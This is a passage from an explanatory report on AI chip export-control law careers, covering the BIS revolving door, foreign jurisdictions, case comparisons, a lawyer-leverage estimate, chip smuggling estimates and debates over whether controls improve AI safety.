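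Lebowitz, for example, drafted charges and negotiated settlements in cases involving chip manufacturers. If a company from one of those cases hired his new firm for the same matter, he would have to stay out of it. Akin hired Borman and Albanese in May 2025, while it was defending Cadence and two months before Cadence settled. A lawyer who had worked on BIS's Cadence investigation could not have joined the defense.

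Former officials also have to protect what they learned from other companies. ECRA generally keeps license applications confidential, so a lawyer who reviewed AMD's applications at Commerce can't use them to help Nvidia.

Ordinary conflicts between clients can be just as awkward. A server manufacturer and a data center operator may use the same law firm while negotiating a sale. If the servers go missing, the manufacturer will want to accuse the operator of lying, and the firm may have to stop representing one or both of them.

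A lawyer who changes employers may need to be admitted to another bar. The Commerce Department accepts bar membership from any state, but Lebowitz was not admitted in Washington, D.C., when he joined Morrison Foerster there, so locally licensed lawyers had to supervise his work.

### The case for and against the revolving door

Defenders of this movement between government and the private sector say it helps both sides. A former official can tell a client how BIS staff are likely to read a rule, which may prevent a violation. Someone who has run compliance at a company can warn BIS when a draft rule requires something exporters cannot do. The prospect of a higher salary later also helps the government recruit lawyers it could not otherwise afford.

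Critics worry that officials will go easy on possible future employers, and that companies can buy knowledge the public paid for. Advice from Timura and Toussaint, whose firm hired Axelrod, gives some support to the second worry. They tell exporters that new policymakers and the loss of institutional memory at BIS may create a "once-in-a-generation" chance to argue for simpler controls. When the most experienced people advise companies and the agency has few experienced staff left to test their arguments, the companies have an advantage even if everyone follows the ethics rules.

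Longer waiting periods would not have prevented much of the recent loss of staff. Former staff told CBS News that the department had essentially fired Borman and Albanese. *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Hindustan Times, describes similar pressure on the head of BIS's technology supply chain office in January 2026. A ban on joining law firms would have made these officials less useful to exporters, but it would not have brought them back to BIS.

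The careers of Kendler and Emme suggest that people leaving government does less harm when people also return. BIS could make returns more likely by keeping senior career jobs secure and filling them promptly. It can do little about pay, because Congress and the president set the federal scale.

### Work outside the United States

People who cannot get a US clearance can work on related controls in other countries. Government jobs there often require local citizenship and nearly always require the local language, but companies and international law firms are more flexible.

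Singapore has become more important to American export lawyers since the November 2026 rule. Chamberlain moved to his firm's Singapore office that September and works on data center projects across Asia, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Singapore Customs enforces the country's own controls under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. Local prosecutors can also use fraud law, as in 2025, when they charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

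Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Lawyers at TSMC and its suppliers must apply both American rules on chip designers and Taiwan's controls on strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025, Taiwan's trade administration added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted companies.

**Japan** is a center for chipmaking equipment and materials. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry licenses exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and in July 2023 it extended the controls to 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Companies such as Tokyo Electron need staff who can compare the Japanese and American rules. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control, an industry body, offers export control exams that can help a newcomer show some knowledge.

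**The Netherlands** has influence because ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Foreign Ministry sets export policy, and a customs office handles licence applications. ASML's lawyers work on Dutch and European law, and also on American law because many of the company's machines contain American parts.

**The United Kingdom** divides the work between the Export Control Joint Unit, which handles licenses, and the Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office, which screens investments under a 2021 law. Many civil service jobs are open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, though sensitive posts require vetting and often several years of UK residence. Private employers include the Cambridge chip designer Arm and London law firms that advise on both American and British controls.

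Foreign lawyers who want to advise on US law usually need an American license. New York lets many of them take its bar exam, often after a one-year master's degree in the United States, and does not require citizenship.

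## How much a lawyer can change where AI chips go

A lawyer's leverage is how much their work changes who obtains AI computing power, compared with what would have happened without them. Lawyers in this field work on decisions about very large numbers of chips, but one who spends a year on a rule covering a million chips has no leverage if a colleague would have written the same rule, or if the president drops it before it takes effect.

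### The seven cases compared

The table measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) where possible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's (*AI Chip Owners*). An H200 counts as one H100e and a B200 as about 2.3. The figures for Super Micro and Megaspeed come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The last column is a judgment based on the public record.

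| Case | What lawyers chose or helped choose | Computing power involved | Who could overrule them | How long the result lasted | Would a replacement have chosen the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule | Wording, such as the presumption against data centers that cannot name their customers | By one forecast, a quarter of China's AI capacity | Treasury, National Security Council, president, Congress | In force since November 19, 2026 | The main ban, yes; the details, perhaps not |
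| H200 licenses | What sellers must certify; how to collect the 25 percent | 879,868 chips approved, far fewer delivered | President; Beijing, by blocking imports | Policy in force since January 2026; Nvidia stopped shipping by November | The sales, yes; the conditions, perhaps not |
| Entity List | Whether the evidence was enough; the ownership test in the Affiliates Rule | Few advanced chips, because Chinese companies already needed a license | Commerce, by not publishing; trade negotiators | DeepSeek not listed; Affiliates Rule in force for six weeks | Probably |
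| Super Micro prosecution | Whom to charge, and with what | About 141,000 H100e, sold before the charges | Justice Department leaders, judge, jury | Trial still to come | Probably |
| Cadence | Moving a listed university's contracts to Phytium; later, the terms of the plea | No AI chips; $45.3 million in design tools | Cadence's managers, BIS, prosecutors | Phytium dealings lasted about six months | A more careful lawyer might have stopped the transfer |
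| Nvidia and Megaspeed | Blocking a customer | At least 136,000 GPUs imported by November 2025 | Chief executive, board | Since June or October 2025 | After Commerce's inquiry, probably; before it, uncertain |
| Benchmark and Manus | Advising that the investment rules did not apply | None directly | The client, the Treasury | The deal closed; a proposed rule would remove the main argument | Yes, since several firms gave the same advice |

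In the H200 case, lawyers had little say over the main outcome. Trump allowed the sales, and Beijing decided how many chips came in. The license records that Mast released listed approved orders as "not shipped", according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The lawyers' conditions still had a small effect, such as ruling out a chip made only for China.

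An individual lawyer had more scope to change the outcome at Cadence, where a deputy general counsel supplied draft letters for the transfer to Phytium. If the lawyer had refused, those dealings might have ended six months earlier. But Phytium received chip design tools, so the effect can't sensibly be measured in H100s.

Megaspeed may have been the largest opportunity for a single in-house lawyer to change where chips went. Epoch AI cites reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs, of which Nvidia cataloged about 86,000. The other 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100 equivalents, because most were probably B200s. A lawyer who had persuaded Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed a year earlier might have kept the company from getting many of them. The claim that the uncataloged chips went to China remains unproven, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

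These cases are also unusual because reporters and lawmakers followed them, and senior officials tend to get involved when that happens. A routine classification or license condition leaves little public record. Lawyers may decide more of those matters themselves, with fewer chips at stake each time.

### The case for unusual leverage

Few companies make or own advanced AI chips. One company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Three major suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and all three have effectively sold out (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*).

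Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. About 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself.

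The law gives American officials unusual control over the AI chip market, because the rules reach chips made abroad and ECRA leaves companies few ways to challenge them. Few people know both the law and the hardware.

Suppose someone drafting the remote access rule had proposed a threshold of 24 million TPP instead of 12 million. A foreign data center could then have given Chinese customers access to about 1,516 H100s, instead of 758, without triggering the new control. The change would have applied in every country except the United States, and a court would have had little basis to review it.

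Drafting choices can also last when the policy around them fails. The AI Diffusion Rule made the foreign direct product provision for chips apply worldwide, and BIS kept that change even though it never enforced the rule's country groups. Whoever proposed the change may have had a more lasting effect than the people who designed the country groups.

The concentration figures cover who owns the chips rather than who uses them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Epoch AI's ownership estimates also exclude smuggled chips. Export controls do not decide which American company gets a chip that stays in the United States, so they have little direct effect on most of the world's AI computing power. A company as large as Nvidia can also take its objections directly to the president.

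### A hypothetical estimate

A simple formula can put rough numbers on one lawyer's direct effect:

Chips affected × chance that this lawyer changes the outcome × share of the intended period the change survives

Imagine a BIS lawyer working on a rule that determines who gets 100,000 H100s. There is a 2 percent chance that her work changes the outcome for those chips. Officials intend the rule to last two years, but a later administration withdraws it after one. The estimate is:

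100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1,000 chips

None of these inputs comes from data. The result is also an average over a 98 percent chance that she changes nothing and a 2 percent chance that her work has an effect equal to 50,000 chips.

The remote access control begins at 758 H100s. A thousand would exceed that and cost $25 million at $25,000 each. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, or about 1,000 every 23 minutes.

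The last factor, the share of the intended period during which a rule is enforced, can matter most. If officials never enforce the rule, that share is zero and the rule has no direct effect, however well it is drafted. This happened with the AI Diffusion Rule's country limits. They may have had indirect effects, which the formula does not count, since some companies probably changed their plans before BIS announced that it would not enforce the limits.

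The Affiliates Rule falls in between. It took effect on September 29, 2025, and applied for about 42 days. If it returns on January 10, 2027, it will have been in force for 9 percent of the time between those dates. Using 9 percent instead of one half would reduce the number of chips in the example from 1,000 to 180.

The three factors also affect one another. A decision about a million chips is more likely to reach the president than a decision about 1,000, so a lawyer's chance of changing it is probably smaller. Multiplying a very large number of chips by the same 2 percent would exaggerate her influence.

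The formula also does not show whether a lawyer's work increases or reduces chip sales to China. A law firm may help a client sell more chips there, while a BIS lawyer may help stop a sale. When memory suppliers have sold out, a chip that a Chinese company cannot buy will probably go to another customer, so the lawyer changes who gets the chip without reducing the world's supply.

### Do presidents and trade talks cancel the work?

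Critics of the claim that lawyers have leverage can point to how often politics has overridden legal work. Trump reversed the policy on H200 sales, and trade negotiators suspended the Affiliates Rule. In November 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) told clients that they would need to adjust their checks when the rule took effect again the following year, but the extended truce kept it suspended.

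Supporters can reply that politicians need a legal text before they can change policy. The remote access rule is good evidence for this. BIS released it on November 16, 2026, only 18 days after *The New York Times* reported officials' suspicions about Alice Huang. The document is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review. Officials are unlikely to have written it all in 18 days, so lawyers and policy staff had probably prepared much of the text already, even if the scandal determined the timing.

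Congress can also make a policy harder to reverse by writing it into law. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify lawmakers before it exports AI chips to China and give Congress power to block the exports, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2, despite a prominent opponent in the White House (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). Most bills never become law, but a president cannot suspend one that does as part of a trade deal unless Congress has allowed it. A committee lawyer who decides whether to include a waiver may therefore affect policy for years.

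A lawyer can influence the details of a policy more than its direction. For example, once Trump agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule, no BIS lawyer could have kept it in force by drafting it differently.

### Would another lawyer have done the same?

The Manus case is the best evidence that lawyers are replaceable, because Benchmark got the same answer from several firms. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case were probably replaceable too. Most federal prosecutors would have wanted to bring charges given the evidence agents gathered.

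A job applicant's effect on chip policy depends on who would otherwise get the job. If the chief counsel's office has ten good candidates, choosing one over another may make almost no difference. An applicant could matter more if the job would otherwise stay vacant, which is more plausible than it was a few years ago because of the recent departures from BIS.

A person who can check an engineer's TPP calculation or trace a company's owners through Chinese-language records is harder to replace than a general regulatory lawyer. But being hard to replace does not guarantee influence, as Matthew Borman's reported dismissal from BIS shows.

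If one law firm refuses to defend an aggressive reading of a rule, the client can ask another. An in-house lawyer who can stop shipments may be harder to get around, because the company would have to overrule or replace its own compliance staff.

### Does smuggling erase the effect?

A rule has less effect if the chips reach China anyway. Researchers have tried to estimate how often this happens, but their evidence is incomplete.

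For an early Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimate, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS, 2025). Where sellers reported their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings for individual cards averaged 400. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable. They combined it with news reports in a statistical model.

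| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The range for Grunewald and Fist comes from CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected their 2024 figure into 2025. Epoch AI reports his result and made its own estimate in two ways:

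- **Diversion.** Epoch added up alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. It then allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000.
- **Resale.** Epoch multiplied the estimated number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added chips that never passed through those sellers. This gave 700,000.

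The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch's central assumption was about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

Super Micro's servers and Megaspeed's uncounted chips also make up most of the alleged total, about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100e in Epoch's list. Sun's guilty plea in October 2026, after Epoch published its report, strengthens the evidence for the Super Micro scheme but does not establish how many servers reached China. The Megaspeed figure remains much less certain, and Epoch's model allows that none of those chips were diverted.

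Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging the results of its simulations, which it acknowledges raised the middle estimate and narrowed the range. Together, the separate ranges run from 180,000 to 2.3 million, which may better reflect how uncertain the number is.

Trade statistics are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At the price of the Super Micro servers, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. The gap may include servers already counted in the other estimates, so it can't safely be added to them. Some of the gap could also arise without smuggling, because importers often record where goods were made while exporters record where they sent them.

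Epoch's middle estimate of smuggled computing power equals about a third of China's total and 3 percent of the world's. That is a serious leak, but smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls still leave Chinese buyers with fewer chips for the same money.

Smuggling should still reduce the estimate of a lawyer's influence. If smugglers got a quarter of the blocked chips into China, the estimate in the example would fall from 1,000 chips to 750. Smuggling also strengthens the case for working in enforcement, where there is more to do.

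Smuggling may also matter less than lawful sales. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved outnumber Epoch's middle estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If Beijing had let them in, China would have gained more computing power from one licensing policy than from years of smuggling.

### Does restricting chips make AI safer?

A lawyer could change where thousands of chips go without reducing the risks from AI. Much of the debate about chip controls is about whether the United States will stay ahead of China. Staying ahead might make AI safer, but that depends on what American developers and officials do with the lead.

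#### Buying time

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls should remain because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. The Institute for Progress wants to go further and bar all exports to China of the deep ultraviolet immersion machines it needs to make advanced AI chips. It also calls for stronger enforcement of the controls on high-bandwidth memory.

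Epoch AI's research supports McGuire's view of the gap. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Memory is the main bottleneck. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic supply of that memory in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11 percent.

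A shortage matters more as AI systems need more computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that GPT-4 required about 25,000 GPUs to train and that experts expect the number to reach millions by 2030.

The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. New capacity worldwide is growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China's total grew at that rate, it would take a little over two years to reach the current American level. The controls don't account for the whole gap, because American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway.

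A two-year lead could let American developers delay a dangerous model for more testing without falling behind, but the export rules don't require this. Developers may instead use the lead, and chips that might otherwise have gone to China, to build more capable systems sooner. If the most advanced systems pose the greatest danger regardless of who builds them, controls on China leave most of that danger in place. The safety case for the controls is stronger for someone mainly worried about Chinese military use or about a Chinese developer releasing a dangerous model.

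#### Keeping track of chips

Controls may also help governments verify a future agreement on AI. If two countries agreed to limit very large training runs, each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had and who was using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, or something similar, to learn how China uses computing power and how companies evade existing policies.

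The remote access rule creates part of such a system. BIS expects sellers to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, according to National Law Review. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Officials could compare those figures with sellers' records and investigate a data center that uses too little power for the chips it claims to run.

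This would still leave large gaps. The rule does not apply to data centers in the United States, and American officials cannot inspect a building full of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia without Beijing's consent. Strict controls can also make verification harder by pushing chips into the black market. BIS knows the buyer of a licensed H200, at least on paper, but it may know nothing about a smuggled one. Export controls alone therefore cannot provide the access to Chinese data centers that an agreement would need.

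#### Self-reliance and rivalry

Opponents of the controls argue that cutting China off encourages it to build its own industry. The Congressional Research Service reports this concern but points out that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working toward over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says American policymakers should take such predictions seriously.

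The self-reliance argument is much stronger against controls on chips alone than against controls on both chips and the equipment for making them. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but a ban on advanced equipment limits how many good chips Huawei can sell them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that access to high-end tools would have greatly increased China's ability to make high-bandwidth memory.

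China's response to the H200 also weakens the argument. When Washington approved sales of the chip, Chinese officials restricted imports to protect domestic suppliers. They evidently wanted self-reliance whether or not American chips were available, though probably in part because they feared future American controls.

The effect on rivalry is harder to judge. CSIS says the controls are primarily about advanced AI, not semiconductors themselves. Chinese leaders who agree have reason to see the controls as an attempt to hold back their country, and may distrust an American proposal for shared safety limits. China has already retaliated with its own export restrictions. But the Busan truce shows that export controls can also give negotiators something to trade. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, which gives Beijing reason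 both to negotiate and to become self-sufficient in chips.

#### Nvidia's argument for selling

Jensen Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. If he is right, refusing to sell does little to slow Chinese AI and sends Nvidia's customers to Huawei. Selling would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and on CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI programs use. The Trump administration also says that the chips it allows are generations behind the latest technology, Axios reports.

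Some of the evidence supports Huang. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it may provide about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. That would make it competitive for some uses of trained models. Huawei can also connect 384 of its chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

But the overall gap is much larger than "nanoseconds" suggests. Huawei's 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The H200 may be old by American standards, but on that measure it is still about twice as fast as the best chip Huawei can supply. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because Chinese software is less reliable.

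The disagreement depends largely on whether each H200 sold to China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the total. In the short term it probably adds to the total, because a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does. If most of the 879,868 chips that BIS approved are H200s or AMD MI325Xs, together they have at least as much computing power as Huawei's estimated production for all of 2026. Delivering all of them would give China roughly twice the computing power it would get that year from Huawei, its leading supplier, alone.

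Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. If Chinese companies expect a steady supply of American chips, they have less reason to invest in Huawei's hardware and software. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it is worried about this. But those limits also mean that Nvidia cannot create the dependence it describes just by getting more licenses from BIS.
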